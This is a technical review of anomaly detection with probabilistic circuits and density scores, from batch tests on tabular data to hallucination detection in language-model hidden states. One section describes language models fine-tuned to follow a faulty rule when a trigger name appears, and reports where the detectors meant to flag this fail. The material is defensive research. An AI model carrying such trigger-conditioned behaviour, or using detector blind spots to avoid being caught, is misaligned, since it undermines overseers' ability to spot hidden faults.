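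Any guarantee of this kind applies only to inputs drawn from the circuit. Wittelsbach and colleagues report that their test can also show when a circuit has failed to capture its dataset. As a simple check, the circuit fits poorly if well over 5% of held-out normal inputs have p-values below 0.05. A low rejection rate doesn't show that the circuit fits well, since a circuit that spreads its probability too widely may reject very few normal inputs and very few anomalies.

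### Comparing a batch with the circuit

A batch of inputs gives a test more information than a single input does. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (Pote and Meel, 2021) presents a test for whether two circuits represent nearly the same distribution, measured by total variation distance. In anomaly detection, however, only the familiar distribution P has a circuit, and the other distribution, Q, is known only through a batch of T inputs.

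*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares P and Q through the outputs of m selected nodes. For an input x, these outputs form the hierarchical likelihood vector,

L(x) = (p₁(x), …, pₘ(x)),

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that node i gives to the variables in its scope. One pass through the circuit computes the whole vector. The hierarchical likelihood distance (HLD) is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the average vectors under the two distributions:

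HLD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

The table shows this calculation for the leaves and root of the two-variable circuit. The last column uses the data from the earlier example of a bad fit, in which (1, 1) and (0, 0) each occur half the time.

| Node | Output for (1, 1) | Average under the circuit | Average under the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| B(x₁; 0.9) | 0.900 | 0.596 | 0.500 |
| B(x₂; 0.8) | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.500 |
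| B(x₁; 0.2) | 0.200 | 0.428 | 0.500 |
| B(x₂; 0.3) | 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| Root | 0.456 | 0.311 | 0.346 |

The absolute differences between the last two columns are 0.096, 0.060, 0.072, 0.040 and 0.035. The square root of the sum of their squares is the HLD, 0.144.

A leaf's average depends only on how often each value of its own variable occurs. If x₁ and x₂ keep their frequencies from the circuit but become independent, all four leaf averages stay the same and only the root's average changes, from 0.311 to 0.279. For two binary variables, these five averages determine the distribution. But forty binary variables have over a trillion joint states, and a few hundred averages are too few to determine a distribution over them. HLD is therefore a pseudo-metric, meaning that two different distributions can be at distance zero.

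The paper proves that HLD is at most √m times the total variation distance, so two distributions that are close in total variation have a small HLD if m is moderate. It also shows that HLD is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of a weighted sum of the node outputs, when the squared weights add up to at most 1.

### Exact averages and the threshold

The test estimates μ_Q by averaging L(x) over the batch. Even a batch drawn from the circuit will differ from μ_P by chance, so the threshold has to allow for that. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of L(x) under the circuit. The batch average then has covariance Σ/T, and for large T the squared distance behaves like a weighted sum of squared standard Gaussians divided by T. The weights are the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure its variance along separate directions. Approximating this sum by a Gaussian with the same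 mean and variance gives the threshold

τ = √[(Tr Σ + z · √(2 Tr Σ²)) / T],

where z is 1.645 for a level of 5%. The test rejects the batch if its distance from μ_P exceeds τ.

Both μ_P and Σ can be computed exactly from the circuit. A node's average output is the product of the node's own distribution and the circuit's marginal over the node's scope, summed over all inputs. For the leaf B(x₁; 0.9), this gives 0.62 · 0.9 + 0.38 · 0.1 = 0.596. Each entry of Σ requires the average product of two nodes' outputs, which involves a product of three circuits. These products are tractable if the circuit is structured-decomposable, because any two nodes then have scopes that are equal, nested or disjoint.

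For a circuit with N nodes, of which m are selected, the worst-case computation time is proportional to m · N² for the averages and m² · N³ for the covariances. These calculations are needed only once, after training. Sampling is faster: inputs drawn from the circuit can estimate μ_P and both traces to any desired precision without building the covariance matrix. Exact computation avoids sampling error, but the test doesn't require it.

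In the two-variable example, Tr Σ is 0.379 and Tr Σ² is 0.084, so the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.03/√T. For a single input the threshold is 1.03, but no input's vector is more than 0.76 from μ_P, so the test can never reject. For a batch of 100 the threshold falls to 0.103, and the test would reject about three quarters of batches in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

The threshold is slightly too low, because a sum of squared Gaussians has a longer upper tail than the Gaussian that approximates it. If one eigenvalue dominates, the actual false-alarm rate is 6.8% at a nominal level of 5%, and 3.8% at a nominal 1%. The excess was about this size in experiments on tabular data, where the test rejected between 5.9% and 6.7% of batches drawn from the circuit itself at the 5% level, and about 3% at the 1% level. (The supplement labels the 1% results as false alarms on real data, but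 its captions appear to be swapped.) Computing the threshold numerically from all the eigenvalues avoids the excess.

### Experiments on tables

The researchers used five public tabular datasets with 14 to 54 variables each and sorted continuous values into bins. In each experiment they treated one class as normal and another as the anomaly, which gave 21 pairs of classes. In the Adult census data, for example, people earning at most $50,000 might be normal and people earning more the anomaly. For each pair, they trained a hidden Chow–Liu tree with four hidden states per variable on half of the normal class and kept the other half for testing. They ran 500 trials for each pair and batch size, including the leaves and sum nodes in the vector.

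They compared HLD with four other batch tests. Root likelihood uses the difference between the average NLLs of a reference sample and the test batch, typicality compares the batch's average NLL with an entropy estimate, and TDI uses the dropout score. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether inputs resemble others in their own sample more than they resemble inputs in the other sample, and doesn't use the circuit's likelihoods. The table gives results at the 5% level.

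| Measure | Batch size | HLD | MMD | Root likelihood | Typicality | TDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection power | 1 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
| | 10 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.276 | 0.352 | 0.275 |
| | 100 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.785 |
| False alarms on real normal data | 10 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
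| | 100 | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| | 1,000 | 0.178 | 0.807 | 0.446 | 0.753 | 0.428 |

HLD detected far more anomalous batches of 10 or 100 inputs than the tests that use a single number per input. On single inputs, its power was 0.040, which is worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

The likelihood tests improve slowly because some anomalies barely change the average NLL. The Connect-4 data consist of board positions labelled by the outcome of the game, and the experiments included three pairs of outcomes. Typicality had an average power of one third here with batches of 100 or more. The spread across pairs implies that it always detected one pair and never the other two, so larger batches would not have helped. HLD had a power of at least 0.998 with batches of 200 or more.

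HLD's small lead over MMD may come from the design of the comparison. HLD uses the circuit's exact averages, but the researchers gave each baseline a reference sample from the circuit no larger than the test batch. Drawing more samples would have taken little compute. When the reference sample and test batch are the same size, the difference between their averages has twice the variance it would have with a very large reference sample, so the baselines performed roughly as if their batches were half as large. At a batch size of 100, MMD had a power of 0.979, higher than HLD's 0.932 at a batch size of 50. Root likelihood had a power of only 0.542 at 100, so the small reference sample doesn't explain its much larger gap with HLD.

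### What the inner nodes add

The paper argues that HLD works because it uses the circuit's whole hierarchy, but its comparison of node types gives little support for this. In the summary of that comparison, which covers only combinations of node types, leaves with sum nodes perform best. The supplement also reports results for leaves alone, which had higher power. Averaged over the five datasets, leaves alone reached a power of 0.577 at batch size 10 and 0.979 at batch size 100, compared with 0.369 and 0.918 for leaves with sum nodes.

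Leaf averages depend only on the frequencies of individual variables, so most of these anomalies must have been visible one variable at a time. One histogram per variable contains the same information and requires no trained circuit. Sum nodes did help on some data, such as Connect-4, where they raised the power at batch size 100 from 0.896 to 0.955.

Using probabilities instead of their logarithms also limits how much nodes with large scopes can contribute to the distance. A typical row of the Adult data has a likelihood of about one in 700,000 at the root, while a leaf over one variable may output 0.5, so even a hundredfold change in the root's output would hardly affect the distance. In the two-variable example, the root was the only selected node that responded to a change in dependence. With many variables, the root contributes almost nothing, and such a change can noticeably affect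 the distance only through nodes with small scopes.

The small-batch results are also inconsistent across experiments. On Sensorless, a dataset of measurements from electric motors, HLD's power at batch size 10 was 0.978 in the main experiment and 0.122 in the comparison of node types, although both used leaves and sum nodes. On Adult, it was 0.968 in the comparison of node types but 0.104 in a comparison of circuit sizes that included a circuit of the same size. The large-batch results are much more consistent.

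HLD is a sum of separate squared differences, so one can also rank the nodes by how much each contributed and look at their scopes. When the researchers trained a circuit on the digit 0 and tested it on 8, the highest-ranked nodes covered the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 does not. They treat such rankings as cues about where the change lies, not as causal explanations.

### Calibration to the model and to the data

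A test is calibrated to the model if it has the intended false-positive rate on batches drawn from the circuit, and calibrated to the data if it has that rate on real normal batches. Exact moments help only with calibration to the model. If the circuit fits normal data imperfectly, the test can detect the mismatch in a sufficiently large batch of normal data.

The two-variable example shows why larger batches make this worse. The threshold is about 1.03/√T, which tends to zero as T grows, while the HLD between the circuit and the data stays at 0.144. If those data are the normal data, nearly every large batch will raise a false alarm. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the batch came from the circuit, but this rejection no longer indicates whether the batch is anomalous.

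Experiments on MNIST digits show the same effect. The researchers made every pixel black or white, treated one digit as normal and another as the anomaly, and tested all 90 ordered pairs at both 7×7 pixels and the full 28×28.

| Batch size | Power, 7×7 | False alarms, 7×7 | Power, 28×28 | False alarms, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.099 | 0.641 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.078 | 0.996 | 0.066 |
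| 100 | 1.000 | 0.081 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.178 | 1.000 | 0.823 |

At full resolution, the test flagged 82% of normal batches of 1,000, but only 6% of same-sized batches drawn from the circuit. The researchers attribute this to poor fit, and samples from the full-resolution circuits show broken, noisy strokes. All the other tests had even higher false-alarm rates at this batch size, between 85.8% and 99.5%. At a batch size of 10, HLD detected 99.6% of anomalous batches with 6.6% false alarms, so small batches work much better than large ones for these data.

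A stricter significance level reduces false alarms, but their rate can remain far above the nominal level. On the tabular data, HLD's false-alarm rate on real batches of 2,500 was 62% at a nominal level of 10% and still 39% at 1%.

HLD's false alarms rise more slowly because of how the researchers trained their circuits, not because HLD is generally robust to misfit. They used EM, and in a hidden Chow–Liu tree each full round of EM makes the frequencies of individual variables match the training data. The leaf averages then match too, however badly the circuit represents the dependence between variables. After the one round of EM worked out earlier, the two-variable circuit still gives about 10% of its probability to patterns that never occur, but its HLD from the data has fallen from 0.144 to 0.040, all of which comes from the root. The test would be equally insensitive to an anomaly that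 changed only the dependence between variables.

Even a circuit with exactly the right form would produce some false alarms, because its parameters are estimated from a finite sample. The Sensorless circuits were trained on only 2,659 examples, and for a batch of 1,000, the resulting errors in the leaf averages increase the variance of the difference by about 38%. This increase alone would raise a 7% false-alarm rate to about 12% if one direction dominated the covariance, or to about 25% if ten directions contributed equally. The observed rate on Sensorless was 35%.

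Setting the threshold on held-out normal batches would calibrate the test to the data, but the test could then miss an anomaly that is closer to the circuit than the normal data are. Replacing μ_P with the average vector of the held-out data removes the offset, but the circuit then only supplies features for an ordinary two-sample comparison. The paper assumes that none of the normal data is available after the circuit is trained, which rules out both remedies. This may be realistic if privacy rules forbid keeping the data, but most detector developers could set some aside.

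### Continuous activations

The paper restricts HLD to discrete variables and leaves continuous ones to future work. A discrete node's output never exceeds 1, but a Gaussian leaf can output up to 40 if its standard deviation is 0.01, and up to 0.4 if its standard deviation is 1. The narrow leaf would dominate the distance, and changing the units of one coordinate would change the result.

Sorting each coordinate of an activation into bins would avoid this problem, as it did for the continuous columns of the tabular data. The test would still require a lot of computation. A hidden Chow–Liu tree with four states and 4,096 coordinates has 16,384 leaves, and their covariance matrix has about 134 million distinct entries, although one could estimate the traces by sampling. Batching is a more basic obstacle, because someone checking whether a single answer from a language model is a hallucination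 has a batch of one.

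## Density scores on features from autoencoders, classifiers and language models

Density can be far more useful for detecting out-of-distribution images when it is estimated on features, the numbers that an image classifier computes in its second-to-last layer, than on raw pixels. The likelihood of a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10 pixels detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.083. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained the same type of flow on features and got an AUROC of 0.961 for the same two datasets.

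### Mammograms compressed to 64 numbers

In *Anomaly Detection using Generative Models and Sum-Product Networks in Mammography Scans*, Dietrichstein, Major and colleagues (2022) fitted circuits to features learned from healthy breast tissue. They cut 2,798 healthy mammograms into patches of 64×64 pixels and trained autoencoders on them. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an input into a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the input from that code. The encoder reduced each patch's 4,096 pixels to a code of 64 numbers, and a RAT-SPN learned the density of these codes. To scan a new mammogram, the researchers moved a window across it in steps of 16 pixels and scored each position by the NLL of its code.

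The three autoencoders tested were a plain one, a variational one (β-VAE) and one that picks its codes from a learned list (VQ-VAE). Each can also score patches without a circuit. The β-VAE uses its bound on the likelihood, and the other two use the reconstruction error, the squared difference between a patch and its reconstruction. The table gives the AUROC for separating abnormal from healthy pixels, averaged over images. It also includes f-AnoGAN, an established detector based on a generative adversarial network.

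| Model | Masses, own score | Masses, circuit | Calcifications, own score | Calcifications, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| β-VAE | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.85 | – | 0.74 | – |

On masses, the circuit significantly improved the plain autoencoder and the VQ-VAE. The jump from 0.58 to 0.88 is large partly because reconstruction error worked so badly. The circuit scored only 0.03 higher than f-AnoGAN, and the difference was not significant. On calcifications, which are small mineral deposits, the circuit gave almost no gain with the plain autoencoder and lower scores with the other two. None of these differences was significant, and there were only 30 test images.

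Dietrichstein and colleagues attribute the poor results on calcifications to dense breast tissue, which made up 40% of those cases and 14% of the mass cases, and suggest trying a higher input resolution. Another likely factor is that the encoder discards small details. Suppose a calcification covers 10 of the 4,096 pixels and changes each by half the full brightness range. Omitting it from the reconstruction adds no more squared error than getting every pixel wrong by 2.5% of the range, so training does little to make the encoder preserve it. The code may then be the same as that of a healthy patch, and no density model fitted to the codes could tell them apart. Reconstruction error is computed from the original pixels, so it can still reflect the missing calcification. This would explain why the circuit helped with large masses but not with small deposits.

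The study did not compare the circuit with a single Gaussian or a nearest-neighbour score on the same codes, so the gain on masses may come from modelling the density of the codes in general rather than from using a circuit.

### Using a circuit as the encoder

In the mammography study, the circuit had no influence on the features. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) used a circuit as the encoder. Their autoencoding probabilistic circuit (APC) models the joint density p(x, z) of the data x and an embedding z, which has its own Gaussian leaves. The APC encodes an input by drawing z from the conditional distribution p(z | x), and a neural network then reconstructs the input from z.

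A small example has one binary variable and a one-dimensional embedding:

p(x, z) = 0.6 · B(x; 0.9) · N(z; −1) + 0.4 · B(x; 0.2) · N(z; 1).

If x = 1, the weights become 0.871 and 0.129, as calculated earlier, so z usually comes from the Gaussian centred on −1. If x is missing, the leaves for x output 1 and the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary neural encoder has no such rule, so the missing value has to be filled in first.

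Braun and colleagues train the circuit and the decoder together. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the NLL of x and z, and a penalty that keeps the embeddings close to a standard Gaussian. Drawing z involves a random choice at each sum node, which blocks ordinary gradients, so they approximate the gradients with an estimator called SIMPLE. Without the NLL term, the average error on MNIST digits with missing pixels rose from 5.1 to 19.9.

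The APC's main benefit is robustness to missing data. Averaged over tests with 0% to 95% of the pixels missing, its squared error on MNIST was 5.1, compared with 35.4 for a variational autoencoder that received zeros in place of the missing pixels. MIWAE, a variational autoencoder trained on incomplete images, is a fairer comparison, and its error was 9.2. The APC also had or tied for the lowest error on all but two of the tabular datasets. When no pixels were missing, a simple classifier trained on the APC's embeddings recognized 88.3% of digits, compared with 96.1% for the variational autoencoder's embeddings. With missing pixels, the average was 86.9% for the APC and 27.5% for the variational autoencoder.

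In a preliminary test of anomaly detection, Braun and colleagues trained an APC on MNIST and plotted histograms of log p(z), the exact log-density of the embedding, for MNIST and seven other image datasets. The MNIST histogram overlapped somewhat with that of FashionMNIST, which contains clothing images, and hardly at all with the rest, while a variational autoencoder's histograms overlapped heavily. They reported no AUROC, and photographs are again easy to distinguish from MNIST digits.

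One weakness of the score p(z) is that the circuit draws every coordinate of z from one of its existing Gaussian leaves, however strange the input is. An unfamiliar image can therefore lower p(z) only if the circuit selects rare leaves or unusual combinations of them.

Few studies seem to have fitted a circuit to the features of a pretrained image or text model, apart from the work of Nielsen and colleagues on hallucinations. Simpler density scores on such features are common, and several of them are small circuits, although they go by other names.

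### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance is the standard density-based score for classifier features. It treats the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The anomaly score of a feature vector x is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the spread in each direction:

score(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

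The NLL of x under the nearest Gaussian is half of this distance plus a constant. An equally weighted mixture of the Gaussians gives nearly the same NLL, at most ln C higher for C classes, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 classes. This mixture is a circuit with one sum node and one leaf per class.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the Mahalanobis score works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The score then missed 31.3% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO dataset with features from one vision transformer and 58.2% with features from another, SwinV2, although SwinV2 is the more accurate classifier.

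The difference came from the lengths of SwinV2's feature vectors, which varied far more, both within and between classes, than those of Gaussian samples would. Longer vectors received higher anomaly scores, whether or not the images were in-distribution. Images of a single colour often produce short vectors and so escape detection. Flows trained on pixels similarly gave these images the highest likelihoods.

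Müller and Hein address this by dividing each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and the score also beat methods based on nearest neighbours. With the best model, the score missed 18.4% of the images in NINCO. Rescaling discards the length, so the score would miss an anomaly that changes only the length.

*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on monitoring physical systems, fits a mixture of 80 Gaussians with independent coordinates to an encoder's output. This is a circuit with one sum node and 80 products. The paper adds a second score, the NLL under the nearest cluster, which leaves out the cluster's weight because the weight penalizes ordinary members of rare clusters. A weight of 0.001, for example, adds 6.9 nats to the NLL of every point in the cluster. For ImageNet classifiers, however, Müller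 and Hein report that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work well as detectors without changing how the classifier is trained.

### A joint model of several layers

An input can look ordinary at each layer of a network and still take an unusual path between layers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, model this path. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the features at each of several layers, then count how often familiar inputs move from each component at one layer to each component at the next. The joint density follows from a recursion:

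αᵢ(z) = p(xᵢ | z) · Σ P(z | z′) · αᵢ₋₁(z′),

where xᵢ is the feature vector at layer i and the sum runs over the components z′ of the previous layer. Adding up the values at the last layer gives the density of all the vectors together.

This is the forward pass of a hidden Markov model, so the method is a smooth, decomposable circuit with Gaussian leaves, although Xu and colleagues don't describe it as one.

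The method had the best AUROC in 33 of 35 tests against detectors that leave the classifier unchanged. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, the joint model's AUROC was 0.970, compared with 0.790 for Mahalanobis distance at the second-to-last layer and 0.959 for a modified version of that distance. Fifteen of the 35 tests used random noise or blobs as anomalies, which several methods detected almost perfectly. The networks were small and much narrower than a language model.

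### Nearest neighbours and flows

A nearest-neighbour score gives a rough estimate of density without a density model. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a version that uses the cosine distance from an input's features to their k-th nearest neighbour among the training examples. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. A large distance means that training examples are sparse in that region. The score can follow clusters of any shape, but it requires storing and searching the training features.

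Flows are the closest alternative to circuits. In *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, Zisselman and Tamar (2020) fitted a Gaussian to a network's activations, then trained a flow to learn how the data depart from it. Their results show that a better density model can improve detection considerably. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with 95% of familiar images accepted, the flow raised the share of ImageNet images detected from 56.7% to 77.5%.

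Cook and colleagues had less consistent results on the larger ImageNet dataset, where their flow's advantage depended on the kind of anomaly and the source of the features. On features from a ResNet50 classifier, the flow reached an AUROC of 0.982 for images of textures, compared with 0.904 for ReAct, a method based on the classifier's outputs. For photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the flow scored 0.818 and ReAct 0.964. With features from a transformer, the flow did slightly better than ReAct on iNaturalist, at 0.922 against 0.900.

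Training the flow for longer made it a worse detector. On CIFAR-10 features, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.961 after one pass through the data and 0.844 after 1,000. Overfitting explains only part of this, because the AUROC started to fall while the NLL of held-out familiar images was still improving. The flow was also assigning higher density to the house numbers. A lower NLL on normal activations therefore would not by itself show that a circuit had become a better detector. Cook and colleagues used a single pass in all their main results, but finding the best stopping point requires examples of anomalies.

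### When the features do not contain the answer

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials from their atomic structure. In each of 264 settings, they trained a network without one group of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, and used that group as the anomalies. Every detector performed close to chance. The best, a cosine nearest-neighbour score, had an average AUROC of 0.531, compared with 0.520 for a flow and 0.513 for Mahalanobis distance.

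Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers with labelled anomalies to test whether the features contained the necessary information. A linear classifier averaged only 0.543 and exceeded 0.55 in just 16% of settings, so in most cases it could barely distinguish familiar from unfamiliar materials, even with labels. Yu and colleagues call this an encoder bottleneck, and a better density model would probably not overcome it. They also identify tasks with a "method bottleneck", where the labelled classifier did clearly better than the average detector. But none of these tasks would qualify if Yu and colleagues had compared the classifier with the best detector.

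Some of the materials treated as anomalies may not have been unfamiliar to the network in a useful sense, since in 111 of the 264 settings it predicted them at least as accurately as the familiar materials. In the other settings, distance and density scores worked better the more accuracy the network lost.

### "Quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) applied similar scores to language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. Most of their detectors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-type names. They then tested whether the detectors could flag Bob-type prompts among harder questions with new names, so the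 normal test prompts also differed from the training data.

The detectors combined a set of features with a score. The features included:

- residual-stream activations;
- attributions, which estimate how much replacing the output of each attention head would change the model's choice between "yes" and "no";
- the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features from a large set;
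- the output of a flow trained on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning.

The local outlier factor, one of the scores, compares how sparse the training data are around an input with how sparse they are around its neighbours. The table gives AUROCs averaged over tasks.

| Features | Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.846 |
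| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.816 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.850 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.639 | 0.827 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance, features treated as independent | 0.729 | – |
| Flow output | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 | – |
| Flow | Density | 0.581 | – |

The flow's density did worst, but this was not a fair test of density estimation, because the flow had learned what was typical of the original model's activations rather than of the trusted Alice-type prompts. Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output, which did use the trusted prompts, reached 0.737. On addition problems, with scores combined across layers, the AUROC was 0.489 for the flow's density and 0.999 for the distance.

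Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabeled test prompts. One such method looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, and it reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It needs a collection that already contains anomalies, so it would not help catch the first one.

The detectors' scores varied widely between tasks. On Llama, they averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, which were about city populations and the sentiment of a text, but the detectors still failed. On Mistral, they averaged 0.91 for populations and 0.49 for sentiment.

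An irrelevant shift can mislead a detector, as happened with the science questions. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Nearly all the test prompts therefore differed from the trusted ones, whichever name they contained, and the average AUROC was 0.42 on Llama and 0.52 on Mistral.

Even the successful detectors may not have been detecting faulty reasoning. On Llama, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.763 on questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer and 0.768 where it gave a wrong one. It may have responded to the type of name as much as to the rule. Consistent with this, detection usually became harder when Johnston and colleagues replaced a single pair of names with 16 names of each type.

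The choice of score mattered less than whether the two kinds of prompts had clearly different activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a 0.97 correlation, and no detector did well where the average activations of the two groups were very close. A circuit fitted to the same activations might well succeed and fail on the same tasks as these detectors.

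One of Johnston and colleagues' scores ranks inputs in the same order as a very simple circuit, which has a single product node and treats the sparse autoencoder's features as independent Gaussians. This score nearly matched the full Mahalanobis distance on activations, but they did not test a deep circuit. None of the studies of learned features described here compares a deep circuit, such as a RAT-SPN, with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours on the same activations, so these studies don't show whether the extra layers of sums and products improve detection.

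## A circuit fitted to language-model hidden states

Nielsen and colleagues fitted a circuit to the activations of language models. Their detector, PCNET, appeared in May 2026, and they believe it is the first circuit used as a density estimator on the residual stream while a model is running. It reached AUROCs above 0.9 on three of four datasets. However, they trained it using labelled hallucinations, and its score is not quite a density.

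### From a hidden state to a score

PCNET scores an answer in four steps:

1. The language model, whose weights stay fixed, reads the question and the answer. PCNET takes the residual-stream vector h at the last token, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. A two-layer neural network f compresses this vector to 128 numbers, z = f(h).
3. A circuit computes a value p(z) from leaves over single coordinates of z. Each leaf mixes a Gaussian, a Laplace and a Student-t distribution. The last two have heavier tails than a Gaussian.
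4. The score is −log p(z). A high score marks the answer as a probable hallucination.

Nielsen and colleagues train the network and the circuit together on 500 labelled states, 250 from factual answers and 250 from hallucinated ones. The loss combines the NLL of the factual states with a penalty on hallucinated states whose NLL is too low to clear a margin of 5 nats. They train for 50 passes through the data and choose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set.

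### The gate on decoding

PCNET also decides when to interfere with the model's writing. Methods that push a model towards truthful answers usually act on every token, which can spoil answers that were already right. Nielsen and colleagues therefore apply a correction only where the score looks anomalous. The strength of their own correction, PC-LDCD, is

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−(NLL − τ))),

where τ is the threshold. The method takes the model's eight candidate tokens and runs the final transformer block for each, to estimate the hidden state that would follow. It then ranks the candidates by

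log P(token) − β · NLL(next state).

Suppose token A has a log-probability of −0.5 and leads to a state with an NLL of 12, while token B has a log-probability of −1.5 and leads to a state with an NLL of 10. If the current state is 2 nats above the threshold, β is 0.88. The totals are −11.1 for A and −10.3 for B, so the method chooses B. If the current state is 5 nats below the threshold, β is 0.007. The totals are then about −0.6 for A and −1.6 for B, so the method chooses A.

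Nielsen and colleagues prove that the correction becomes negligible as β goes to zero. At any fixed β, though, a candidate's total can shift by β times the largest NLL among the candidates. With β = 0.01 and an NLL of 300, that is 3 nats, enough to reverse a twenty-to-one preference between two tokens. Scoring a state takes less than 2% of the computation in one transformer layer. The eight look-ahead passes take much more, but they are needed only for flagged tokens.

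### Detection results

The experiments covered four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. CoQA contains conversations about a passage, and SQuAD v2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Each result is an average over three random seeds, with a quarter of the question–answer pairs held out for testing.

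The table compares PCNET's AUROC with that of HaloScope, the strongest baseline, which learns from unlabelled answers.

| Model | Detector | CoQA | SQuAD v2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | PCNET | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| | HaloScope | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | PCNET | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| | HaloScope | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
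| Mistral-7B | PCNET | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| | HaloScope | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PCNET | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| | HaloScope | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

PCNET led in every setting, but on the largest model its lead on the first three datasets was at most 0.02, which is within the variation between seeds. The 4B model did better on TruthfulQA than the 7B and 8B models, which runs counter to Nielsen and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models separate truth from falsehood more clearly.

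The other baselines were much weaker. Token probabilities worked only on TriviaQA, where they scored 0.76 to 0.82. The semantic entropy probe (SEP), which predicts how much a model's sampled answers would disagree in meaning, averaged between 0.46 and 0.62.

Many of the baselines have an F1 of 0.67, which is about what a useless detector would get. On a balanced test set, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 · 0.5 · 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. Each threshold is chosen to maximize F1, so a useless detector can get this score by flagging everything. PCNET's F1 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-1B was 0.69.

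Two ablations varied the size of the training set and the dimension of the projection. On CoQA, 100 training examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.99 with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.97 with Mistral-7B. On TruthfulQA, performance improved up to 750 examples and then fell slightly. Across projections of 32 to 512 dimensions, the mean AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 with no clear trend. Nielsen and colleagues chose 128 dimensions because that gave the best alignment between the correction direction and the factual states. Even at that size, only 48% of the dimensions were positively aligned, about what one would expect by chance.

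### Whether the density is exact

The paper describes the NLL as exact, but the proof of normalization requires every leaf to be a proper distribution. PCNET raises each leaf to a learned power, which breaks this condition. For example, a standard Gaussian raised to the power 0.5 integrates to about 2.24. If all 128 coordinates had such a leaf, their product would integrate to about e¹⁰³ instead of 1.

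A constant error of this kind would not change the ranking of inputs under a single product, but it makes the training loss misleading. Raising a leaf's density to the power 0.5 halves its NLL everywhere. For data from a standard Gaussian, the average NLL per coordinate appears to fall from 1.42 to 0.71. Dividing the leaf by its area, 2.24, adds 0.81 and gives 1.52, so the fit is worse. Over 128 coordinates, the loss appears to improve by 91 nats while the true fit worsens by 12. Under a sum node, different powers also give the branches different totals, so the weights are no longer the probabilities of the branches. Correcting the error takes little computation, since each leaf covers one variable and software can compute its area numerically.

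The learned projection causes a larger problem. If the network shrinks every z tenfold and the leaves become ten times narrower to match, the density rises by a factor of ten in each of the 128 coordinates. The NLL then falls by 128 · ln 10 ≈ 295 nats, although the fit is no better and the ranking of inputs is the same.

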